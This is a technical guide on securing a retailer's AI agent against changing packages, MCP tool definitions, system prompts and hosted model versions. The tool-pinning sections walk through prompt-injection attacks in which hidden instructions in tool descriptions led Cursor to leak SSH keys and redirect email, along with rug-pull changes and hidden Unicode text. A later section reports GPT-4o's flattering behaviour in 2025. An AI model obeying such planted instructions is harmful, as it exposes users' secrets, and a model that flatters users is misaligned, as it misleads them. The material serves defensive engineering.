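If everyone waited before accepting a new package, the wait would still stop attacks that scanners, researchers or maintainers catch in time, but it would only delay those that nobody notices until a user is harmed. Attackers could also write malware that stays inactive longer than the usual wait. For now, many people don't wait, as the LiteLLM download figures show.

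Paterson would rather have the registry hold each new release for a while before distributing it. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, calls this an upload queue. Debian similarly keeps new packages in its development version for several days before they can move toward the next release. A queue would protect people who never change their installer's settings, and scanners could examine each release before anyone could install it. The registry would need its own fast route for security fixes, which attackers would try to use.

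## Pinning tools and prompts

A package is a file, so the retailer can decide when to install the next version, but other companies can change its refund and tracking tools at any time. The retailer can still pin the tool descriptions the model reads, and it can pin its own system prompt in much the same way.

### How an agent learns about its tools

MCP calls the agent's software the client. The client sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of every tool it offers. The payment company's server might return this one:

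```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment method.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "note": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The input schema lists the values the tool accepts. The client adds the tool's definition to the text the model reads, along with the system prompt and the customer's message. To issue a refund, the model writes the tool's name and the values, and the client sends them to the server.

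The model doesn't have access to the code behind the tool, so it has to rely on the description. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that a model can't distinguish a description from a system prompt once both are in its context. Anyone who can edit the description can therefore give the agent instructions.

A server may return different tool definitions the next time the client asks. The change is often legitimate. For example, a database server may add a tool for each new table. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, allows the list of tools to change over time and to depend on the client's credentials.

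### An approved tool that changes

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments in which a tool's description was enough to take control of Cursor, an AI coding program. In one, the tool added two numbers, but its description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and pass the contents in an extra parameter called `sidenote`. The model did so. Cursor's approval prompt for the call did not show the whole input, so the user could not see the key.

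In the other experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious one that added numbers. The description of the adding tool said that all email had to go to the attacker's address. The model sent it there even when the user named a different recipient. The attack works even if the adding tool never runs, because the model only has to read its description.

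A user who reads descriptions carefully might refuse a tool with a malicious one. An attacker can avoid this by offering a harmless description, waiting for approval, and then changing it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026) describes Invariant Labs' demonstration, in which a server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The second time the server started, it returned a new description that made the agent forward the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker.

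The retailer's agent could have the same weakness. The model reads the carrier's description of the tracking tool alongside the definition of the refund tool, so someone who took over the carrier's server could try to trigger refunds without attacking the payment company.

So far this seems to be mostly a laboratory attack. PolicyLayer, which sells protection against it, had found no confirmed case with a named victim by April 2026. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions and found none, though his scanner would have missed disguised ones. Since developers often change their tools for ordinary reasons, nearly all the changes a deployer finds will probably be legitimate.

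### What the specification and the clients do

The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, makes changes easier to notice but does not require anyone to approve them. A tool definition has no field for a version or a digest. A server should notify clients when its tool list changes, but only those that have asked to be notified. According to the list of revisions from Model Context Protocol (2026), each tool list must now specify how long a client can reuse it before requesting it again.

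The notice indicates that the client's copy of the tool list is out of date, but not that the user should approve the tools again. A dishonest server can also choose not to send it. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call. This suits a programmer watching a coding assistant better than a retailer whose agent looks up parcels overnight, unsupervised.

Clients can be stricter than the specification. Cursor became stricter in one respect after *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reported a flaw in how it remembered approvals. Cursor reads a configuration file that lists each MCP server's name and the command that starts it, but it had tied the user's approval only to the name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could therefore add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace it with one that took control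 of the colleague's computer. Cursor would then run the new command every time the colleague opened the project.

The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, according to GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). Since version 1.3, released on July 29, 2025, Cursor has required approval again after any change to the entry, even an added space. This protects the command that starts a server, but not the descriptions that the server returns later, which a remote server can change without anyone editing the file.

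There is less evidence about other clients. *MCP-38* (2026), a threat catalog published in March, states that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) evaluated the protections in existing clients and found that some had effective controls and others needed improvement. Clients change often, so the retailer should test its own. It can approve a tool on a small test server, change one word of its description, reconnect, and check whether the client alerts the user or blocks the tool.

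### Pinning a definition

If the client doesn't object, the retailer can add its own check in a gateway, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools:

1. Fetch the full list with the agent's own credentials, and have someone read every definition.
2. Rewrite each definition in a standard form, with the keys in alphabetical order and no spaces or line breaks between them. Leave the text inside quotation marks alone.
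3. Compute a SHA-256 digest of each definition, and store it with the approved text and the server's version number.
4. Whenever the client fetches the list again, repeat steps 2 and 3 before the model sees it, and compare the digests.
5. Pass on the definitions that match. Hold back any that are new or changed until someone has read the differences and approved them.

The standard form prevents false alarms. Without it, the digest would change if a server swapped the order of a tool's name and description, even though the meaning stayed the same. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends a separate digest for each tool. A long list arrives in several pages, so a digest of a whole reply can change just because the server divided the list differently.

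The digest should cover the tool's whole definition. The personal project *hardened-mcp-server*, by jkelly-dev1, tested eight changes to a tool, and a digest of only what the approval window showed caught one of them. Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, includes a function for this kind of digest check in its AI software kit. The code, as shown by Socket, covers the description, input schema and title, but developers have to store the digests and decide how to handle a mismatch.

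That still omits the annotations, which are the server's own labels for how a tool behaves. One of them marks a tool as read-only. If the retailer's client skipped confirmation for read-only tools, an attacker could remove a safeguard by changing that label. (The specification tells clients not to trust annotations from untrusted servers.)

The person approving a definition also has to see everything the model will read. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that most screens don't display but a model may still read. An attacker can write instructions in them. Checking the digest would catch hidden text added later, but not text already there at the first approval, so the gateway should reject such characters or make them visible.

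Where the check runs also matters. A server can return different lists for different credentials, so a hostile one could send clean definitions to the retailer's nightly scanner and altered ones to the agent. The gateway avoids this by checking each reply just before the model receives it, which also removes the need to choose a scanning interval. Bharti notes that an earlier study recommended rescanning tools periodically but didn't say how often.

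The retailer can also keep the definitions in its own source code. Vercel offers a program that copies them there, so the model reads the retailer's copy while its calls still go to the live server. A changed description then never reaches the model, but the copy can become outdated. If the payment company switched `amount` from dollars to cents, an agent using the old definition would refund a hundredth of the right sum. The retailer should keep comparing its copy with the live definition, and send refund requests to its staff while a change is waiting for approval.

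### Changes with and without a new version number

Most changes the gateway finds will be honest edits, so the retailer needs to know which changes to look at first. trackr.live suggests using the server's version number. If both the definition and the version changed, the change goes into the ordinary approval queue. If only the definition changed, someone should investigate immediately.

Developers usually reword descriptions as part of a new release, while an attacker may want to keep the change unnoticed. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0". Its owner later makes it search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, but keeps the label "v1.0" so that the client won't ask for approval again.

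Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of honest changes and 50% of malicious ones come with a new version number. An unchanged version number is then ten times as common among malicious changes as among honest ones (50% against 5%). A new version number is only weak evidence of honesty, because it is still about half as common among malicious changes as among honest ones (50% against 95%).

An attacker who controls the server can easily satisfy the rule by raising the version number in the same edit that changes the description. If every attacker did this, a new version number would provide almost no reassurance. The rule should therefore affect only how quickly someone reviews a change. The gateway should hold back every changed description, with or without a new version number, until a person approves it.

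The version number is also imprecise because it applies to the whole server, so a new version could accompany a change to any of its tools. The specification recommends but does not require that servers identify themselves. *ETDI* proposes that publishers sign each definition and never alter a published version. Then someone who took over the server without the signing key could not produce a valid new definition, though a dishonest publisher still could.

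### When the code changes and the description doesn't

In September 2025, someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. The security company Koi found that the package's author had copied Postmark's real code from GitHub. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the author controlled. According to Koi, nothing else changed. A digest of the tool's definition would have stayed the same, and the version rule would have treated the release as routine.

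Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. Koi says the author spent a long period earning users' trust with the earlier versions, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates them all within two days. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organizations were using the package, while Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total. Mirrors and scanners download packages too, so the number of victims may have been much smaller.

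Because postmark-mcp ran on its users' own machines, a lock file would have kept them on an earlier version, and comparing the package with Postmark's public code would have shown the extra line. If it had run on a remote server, users would have had no file to compare. A signature would not have helped either, because it covers the release including any hidden routine, as *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out.

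For a remote tool, the retailer can compare answers instead. *ProbeID* saves a tool's answers to a set of test calls when the deployer approves it, then later repeats a secret random selection of those calls. If an altered tool still gives the original answer to a fraction $\rho$ of the test calls, then $m$ of them will expose it with probability

$$1-\rho^m$$

If the tool gives a different answer to one call in twenty, $\rho$ is 0.95. Ten test calls would catch this about 40% of the time, and 64 would catch it about 96% of the time. If only one answer in a thousand differed, 64 test calls would catch it about 6% of the time. The selection has to be secret because a tool that could identify the test calls could answer only those correctly.

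The researchers tested this check with an agent doing 16 tasks, using servers that kept their descriptions but altered some of their answers. Altered answers affected 15 tasks without the check and 9 with it. The agent appeared to complete every task either way, so its success rate would not have revealed the problem. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behavior.

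An alarm from this check usually won't mean an attack. Of the seven tools that changed in the 77-day experiment, three returned updated weather information. Three others changed the wording of their error messages after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a supporting library.

Test calls also have to be harmless, so the retailer can't check its refund tool by issuing real refunds. The payment company may offer a test mode, but that could run different code from the live service. No number of test calls would have exposed postmark-mcp, because the tool sent each email as requested and returned the normal reply.

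### Limiting what a tool can do

The retailer should assume that some changes will get past its checks, and limit the damage they can do. It could set limits like these:

- The refund tool can return at most what the customer paid. Staff must approve any refund over $100, and the tool stops for the day after $5,000.
- The tracking tool receives a tracking number and nothing else, so a dishonest carrier would not get names, addresses or order details from the agent.
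- The agent can call only the tools on an approved list, so a tool that a server adds later does nothing until someone approves it.

If an attacker changed the carrier's tool description to make the agent issue false refunds, the retailer would lose at most $5,000 a day. The retailer has to enforce these limits in the gateway or in its own account settings, because the agent might follow the attacker's text over an instruction in the system prompt.

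Limits on the agent's calls would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which added the hidden recipient after the agent had made its call. The copies presumably went out through Postmark's own service, so a rule that let the tool contact only Postmark would have allowed them too. The sender could have found the copies by comparing the recipients in its mail log with those the agent had requested. The sender could also have reduced the harm by not sending password resets and other sensitive messages through the tool.

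### Three altered prompts at xAI

The retailer writes its own system prompt, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also wrote its own before the three incidents with its Grok chatbot in 2025.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI let users read the prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction after people pointed it out.

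In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 one morning. Someone had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

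In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. This time xAI blamed a code update made on the night of July 7 that accidentally added old instructions to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI had promised constant monitoring two months earlier, but the update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and restructured the system.

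That may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed its published prompt over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both changes came shortly before the posts, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. Willison found that some of the wording xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

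### Checking the prompt the model receives

xAI's promise to review every prompt edit fits the February incident best. By its own account, someone bypassed the review in May, and in July the instructions came from a code update. A check on the finished prompt would have covered more of this:

| Incident | What xAI blamed | Would a required second reviewer have stopped it? | Would a digest check on the finished prompt have stopped it? |
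|---|---|---|---|
| February | An employee who didn't ask | Probably | Yes, unless the employee could also approve the new digest |
| May | Someone who got around the review | No, since they bypassed the process | Yes, with the same exception |
| July | A code update that added old instructions | Only if the reviewer had noticed the code's effect on the prompt | Yes, if the check ran after the code had added them |

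For the retailer, this means two people must agree to a prompt change, and the person who writes it must not be able to sign the new manifest alone. Staff who edit prompts through a settings page must follow the same process.

The agent's software can then assemble all the fixed instructions, compute their digest, and compare it with the one in the manifest before adding the date and the customer's name. If the digests differ, the software should use the stored copy of the approved prompt and alert someone. The check should run in the last program that can alter the instructions, since it would not cover anything added afterward.

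A reviewer can still approve a bad instruction, as may have happened with the July 4 edit. Reviewers can't reliably predict how one new sentence will affect thousands of conversations, so the retailer should also run its tests with the old and new prompts and compare the answers. None of these checks cover instructions added by the hosted model's provider, because that text never passes through the retailer's software.

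## What a hosted model's name guarantees

The retailer can control which version of its hosted model it uses only through the name it puts in the request. A snapshot name always refers to one fixed version, while the provider can move an alias to a newer one. The two kinds of name can look alike. Anthropic keeps `claude-opus-5` on a single version, but DeepSeek, which hosts its own open-weight models, moved `deepseek-flash` to a new model five weeks after introducing the name.

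### Fixed names and moving names

Anthropic makes the most definite promise. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and releases every updated version under a new ID. Its IDs used to end in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the same name without the date was an alias for the newest snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, IDs have had no date, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, though a deployer who remembers the old rule could easily mistake it for an alias.

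The promise covers the model but not the software around it. Anthropic says it may change the router that sends each request to a server, the classifiers that check for unsafe content, and the sampling logic that picks each token. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior and are the most likely explanation when behavior changes under a stable ID.

OpenAI offers both kinds of name. `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. OpenAI recommends its other models for production use. Some models have both a plain name and a dated one, such as `gpt-image-2-2026-04-21`. The service around a dated version can still gain features. In August, OpenAI added support for transparent backgrounds to that version, though only for requests that ask for them.

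Behavior can also change for customers who leave a setting unspecified, because the provider can change the default. On May 29, 2026, OpenAI changed its default prompt caching from temporary storage in memory to 24-hour retention for organizations without a zero-data-retention arrangement. This shouldn't affect the model's answers, but a retailer that had made promises to its customers about data storage would want to know about it.

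Google divides the names in its Gemini API into four types:

| Type | Example | What Google promises |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | `gemini-3.5-flash` | The model "usually" doesn't change |
| Preview | `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` | At least two weeks' notice before deprecation |
| Latest | `gemini-flash-latest` | The name moves with each release, after two weeks' notice by email |
| Experimental | `lyria-realtime-exp` | Nothing; the model may change or disappear |

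A model name with "latest" in it can point to a less finished model. In January 2026, Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview version, which a stable version replaced in May.

The promise for preview names doesn't make clear whether Google can swap the model behind one. In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026), a customer on Google's developer forum asked about this because the customer's scores for short audio clips had become less consistent, even though the settings had been the same since April. The customer also asked for a name that never changes. The inconsistency alone doesn't show that Google changed anything, but Google had swapped the model behind a preview name in March, when it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

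DeepSeek reassigns its model names most freely. Its *Change Log* shows that `deepseek-v4-flash` referred to a preview model in April 2026, a retrained version from July 31, and a model with a new architecture, V4.1 Flash, from September 10. A retailer that approved the name in April would have used three different models in under five months without editing its code. Other companies can also host DeepSeek's models, so a deployer may find a more exact name elsewhere. For example, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* is the August version of DeepSeek's larger model under a dated name.

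### An early comparison of two snapshots

In 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this by comparing the March and June versions on the same questions. The paper's first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

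Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out problems with both results. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so the test had measured a change in how the model guessed. In the programming test, the June version had put its code between the marks that chat windows use to display code. The test ran the whole answer, including the marks, and counted the resulting error as a failure. The original researchers later added composite numbers to the prime test, and the revised test showed accuracy falling from 84% in March to 51% in June.

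The study also doesn't show a change made without telling users, because OpenAI had published the two versions as separate snapshots, `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`. Customers could temporarily stay on the March version by using its snapshot name. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before moving the alias `gpt-4` to the June version.

Still, a change in formatting can do harm. Software that directly ran the code GPT-4 wrote would have started failing on the day the alias moved, even if the code was as good as before. The retailer's agent could fail in the same way if a new version added a friendly sentence before each refund request.

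### How long a snapshot lasts

A snapshot protects the retailer only until the provider retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models, and customers can't count on more. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, exactly 60 days later. An earlier version of the policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months. According to the company's list of past retirements, notices in January and June 2025 gave about six months, and those since August 2025 have given two to four.

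Anthropic also gives each active model a tentative earliest retirement date. That date is July 24, 2027 for Claude Opus 5. It was October 15, 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic could now announce that model's retirement at any time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted about fourteen months, from its September 2025 snapshot date to November 30, 2026.

Other companies' notice periods vary widely:

| Service | Notice before retirement | What an old name does afterward |
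|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | At least 60 days | Returns an error |
| OpenAI's API | Six months for the speech model `whisper-1` in 2026; other models may differ | Stops working |
| Google's Gemini API | Two weeks for previews; 0 to 29 days for several stable models in late 2026 | Often reaches a newer model |
| DeepSeek's API | 0 days to three months in 2026 | Often reaches a newer model for a while |
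| DigitalOcean, which hosts other companies' models | 14 days | Returns an error |

DigitalOcean removes a model from its control panel a week before retiring it, but requests to the model keep working until then. An engineer who checked only that the agent was still running would miss this warning.

Retirement dates also depend on where the retailer buys the model. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own dates for Claude. Google's two services for Gemini, the cloud service and the Gemini API, can also differ. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user reported that one Google page listed no shutdown date for the model while another listed October 20, 2026. Requests to a retired model typically return an error on the cloud service, according to Google, whereas the Gemini API often passes them to a newer model.

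### Errors and automatic replacements

On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been available for only eight weeks, and `gemini-3.7-flash` was a stable model name. Google had given no earlier warning in its release notes, though it may have emailed customers.

Google gave more notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September it had told customers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced on November 2 that from December 1 it would send requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to a different product line and rejects some of the old settings. On December 1, it also gave two weeks' notice that it would send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had released Argon in October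 as its most capable model. The two models cost the same per token, but Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which makes those requests slower and more expensive.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that automatically replacing a model is worse than shutting it down, which makes every request fail, so engineers notice immediately. After a replacement, only requests that use a setting the new model rejects will fail. Most will still succeed, but with a model the deployer may never have tested.

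Whether an error is better than a similar replacement model depends on what the model is used for. If it only answers questions about opening hours, a similar model is probably better than none. The retailer's agent can issue refunds, so the retailer should prefer an error, after which its own software can switch to the second approved model in the manifest. Google doesn't offer a choice between the two on the Gemini API, so the retailer has to stop using the old name before the replacement date.

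### Documented changes

Providers have admitted to changes with several causes, and a pinned name protects against only some of them. In the table, a "pinned name" is a snapshot the customer chose before the change.

| Change | How long it lasted | When the provider told users | Would a pinned name have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o became flattering in ChatGPT, April 2025 | About four days | In vague terms at release; in detail after withdrawal | Yes, for API customers |
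| DeepSeek planned to answer V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | DeepSeek dropped the plan | Four days ahead | Yes, but only at another host |
| Three faults in Anthropic's serving system, August–September 2025 | From a few days to a month | From September 9, after fixing two of them | No |
| Poor image encoding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Three days | When OpenAI fixed it | No |
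| Claude Code used less reasoning by default, March 2026 | 34 days | At the time, inside the program | No |
| Claude Code repeatedly discarded its earlier reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | In a report after the fix | No |
| Claude Code got a prompt line demanding shorter answers, April 2026 | 4 days | In a report after the withdrawal | No |

### New models under old names

OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users noticed that the new version praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier one on April 28. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests and a trial with some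 users looked good.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it had expected the effects to be subtle. ChatGPT users could not choose the older version, but a company calling a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API would have kept it.

DeepSeek (2026) announced on September 10 that from September 14 it would answer all API requests for `deepseek-v4-pro` with V4.1 Flash, at Flash's price, until it released V4.1 Pro. In an email to customers, reproduced in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)* (lionkor, 2026), the company justified the switch by saying that Flash had beaten V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed in extensive tests.

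DeepSeek then decided to keep V4 Pro available after September 14 at the existing price, "in response to user demand", according to its change log. That fits reports that customers complained, though DeepSeek doesn't mention complaints. Customers had reason to object even if the test results were accurate, because four days is little time to test a replacement on their own tasks.

DeepSeek had already replaced the preview version of V4 Pro with the official release on August 13 under the same name, so keeping the name did not give customers a fixed model either.

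### Faults in the serving system

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware: NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It aims for the same quality on all of them, so customers don't need to know which one answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025:

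- A routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- A wrong setting on some TPU servers corrupted the tokens they generated. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A bug in the compiler for the TPUs disrupted the step that finds the most likely next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

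The weights stayed the same throughout, so pinning the model ID did not protect a customer from bad answers. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints hard to interpret. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

*Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, first described two of the faults on September 9. The routing error had begun five weeks earlier, on August 5. Anthropic published its full explanation on September 17. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. He thought Anthropic's planned fixes relied too much on broader tests of the model's answers.

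A fault that affects only some requests is hard for a customer to notice. Suppose the routing error had raised the retailer's rate of badly formatted refunds from 10% to 30%, but only for the misrouted requests. Even in the worst hour, the overall error rate would have been:

$$0.84 \times 10\% + 0.16 \times 30\% = 13.2\%$$

The alarm described earlier, which goes off at 16 errors in 100 test requests, would have caught this only about one time in four.

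OpenAI had a smaller fault of this kind when it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. A bug in how the system encoded images made the models worse at understanding them. OpenAI fixed it on September 25, announced the fix in its changelog, and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

Here the repair changed what ran under an existing model name. If the retailer had approved GPT-6 Sol on September 23 for judging photos of damaged goods, its test results would have been out of date two days later. The model would probably have become better at the task. But if the retailer had set a low threshold for sending photos to staff because the model often misread them, it would have had to choose the threshold again.

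### Changed defaults and prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends requests to the same models that API customers use, but it adds its own instructions and settings. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in those additions. The changes affected Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

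On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. A message in the program explained the change. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results at the medium setting, but users found the assistant less intelligent, and the company restored the higher default on April 7. The change should not have affected anyone who had explicitly chosen a level.

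On March 26, Anthropic tried to make conversations resume faster after a break. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so Claude can refer back to why it made each decision. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, after such a break, it deleted all but the latest piece of reasoning on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

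The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Unlike the altered prompts at xAI, this line had been tested for several weeks, with no problem found. Anthropic then ran wider tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

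A 3% drop on one test is modest evidence, especially since Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the normal variation between runs. The company says the prompt line hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes, so the drop may not measure everything users noticed. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the Claude Code prompt.

These changes would not have affected the retailer's agent if it called the API directly, but they could have if it was built with the Agent SDK, even with a pinned model ID. Anthropic delivered the fixes in numbered versions of the software, so a lock file that kept an older version would probably have kept out the reasoning bug and the new prompt line. The retailer therefore has to pin the SDK as well as the model.

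### Adding the promises to the manifest

The hosted model's entry in the manifest should also include the platform that sells the model, the earliest retirement date, and whether the model's name will return an error or reach another model after retirement. Where the provider allows it, the retailer should set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, so that a new default doesn't apply to its requests.

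The retailer should also record the API version, because changing it can change which settings the same model accepts. Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related ones from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests to that version fail if they include them. Earlier versions still accept them for some older models. An engineer who upgraded the API version for another reason could break the agent or lose a setting that the retailer's baseline tests used.

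If a model name will later point to a different model, the retailer could put an expiry date in the manifest and have the agent's software refuse to use the name after it. Then, if the retailer missed the email about the change, the agent would obviously fail instead of issuing refunds with an untested model. The expiry date should fall at least a few days before the replacement, and the retailer should start testing a successor as soon as it receives notice.

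Someone should also check more than one of the provider's pages. In November, DeepSeek still had an announcement online that V4 Pro requests would go to V4.1 Flash from September 14, although it correctly stated in its change log that V4 Pro would remain available.

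## Detecting that a hosted model has changed

Release notes and status pages cover only the changes a provider knows about and chooses to report. To notice the rest, the retailer has to compare its endpoint's current outputs with earlier ones. Its daily test of 100 refund requests already does this for one task but misses most small changes. Researchers have developed cheaper tests that catch much smaller changes. These tests check whether the model's output has changed at all, so the retailer still has to find out whether a change matters.

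Three tests for detecting changes in a hosted model need different things from the endpoint. Logprob tracking needs the probabilities behind the model's choice of token. Border-input tracking needs a temperature setting close to zero. Stability Monitor needs only a large number of ordinary answers.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some endpoints return log probabilities, or logprobs, for the model's most likely next tokens. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a 50% chance becomes −0.69 and a 49% chance becomes −0.71. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, and 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

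Logprobs are much more informative than answers. The retailer would need to count tens of thousands of answers to distinguish a 50% chance from a 49% chance. Logprobs show the difference almost directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by batching and hardware.

The test works like this:

1. Send the endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the logprobs. Repeat this until there are, say, ten responses.
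2. Later, collect ten more responses in the same way.
3. For each token $i$, compute its average logprob in the old responses, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the new ones, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. If a response doesn't list a token, use the lowest logprob in that response.
4. Average the differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose the responses list only two tokens. One token's average moves from −0.70 to −0.75 and the other's from −1.20 to −1.10, so $S$ is 0.075. To find out whether that is a lot for this endpoint, the retailer can use a permutation test. It mixes all twenty responses together, divides them at random into two groups of ten, and computes $S$ again. After doing this $B$ times, it counts how often a random division gave a difference at least as large as the real one:

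$$\hat p = \frac{\text{number of random divisions with } S^{(b)} \ge S}{B}$$

If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions reach 0.075, $\hat p$ is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The test doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

### The problem with testing every hour

Scientific papers often treat a result as significant when $\hat p$ is below 0.05, which means accepting a 5% false-alarm rate. That is far too high for monitoring. Someone who tested 100 endpoints every hour would get

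$$100 \times 24 \times 0.05 = 120$$

false alarms a day. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, those endpoints would really change about once every four days, so there would be about 500 false alarms for each real change. Even the retailer, with one endpoint, would get more than one false alarm a day.

Limiting 100 endpoints to one false alarm a month requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 73,000 per test. A permutation test with ten old and ten new responses can barely reach that threshold, because twenty responses can be divided into two groups of ten in only 92,378 ways.

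For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used a different rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. Each group covered a full day, so busy and quiet hours affected both equally. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The first condition filtered out small shifts, and the second prevented constant alarms from endpoints that were always noisy.

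This rule suits sudden changes. If a provider moved its customers to a new model gradually over a week, each day's responses would look much like the previous day's, and the rule might never trigger an alarm. The retailer should therefore also compare new responses with the ones it saved when it approved the model.

### Which endpoints changed

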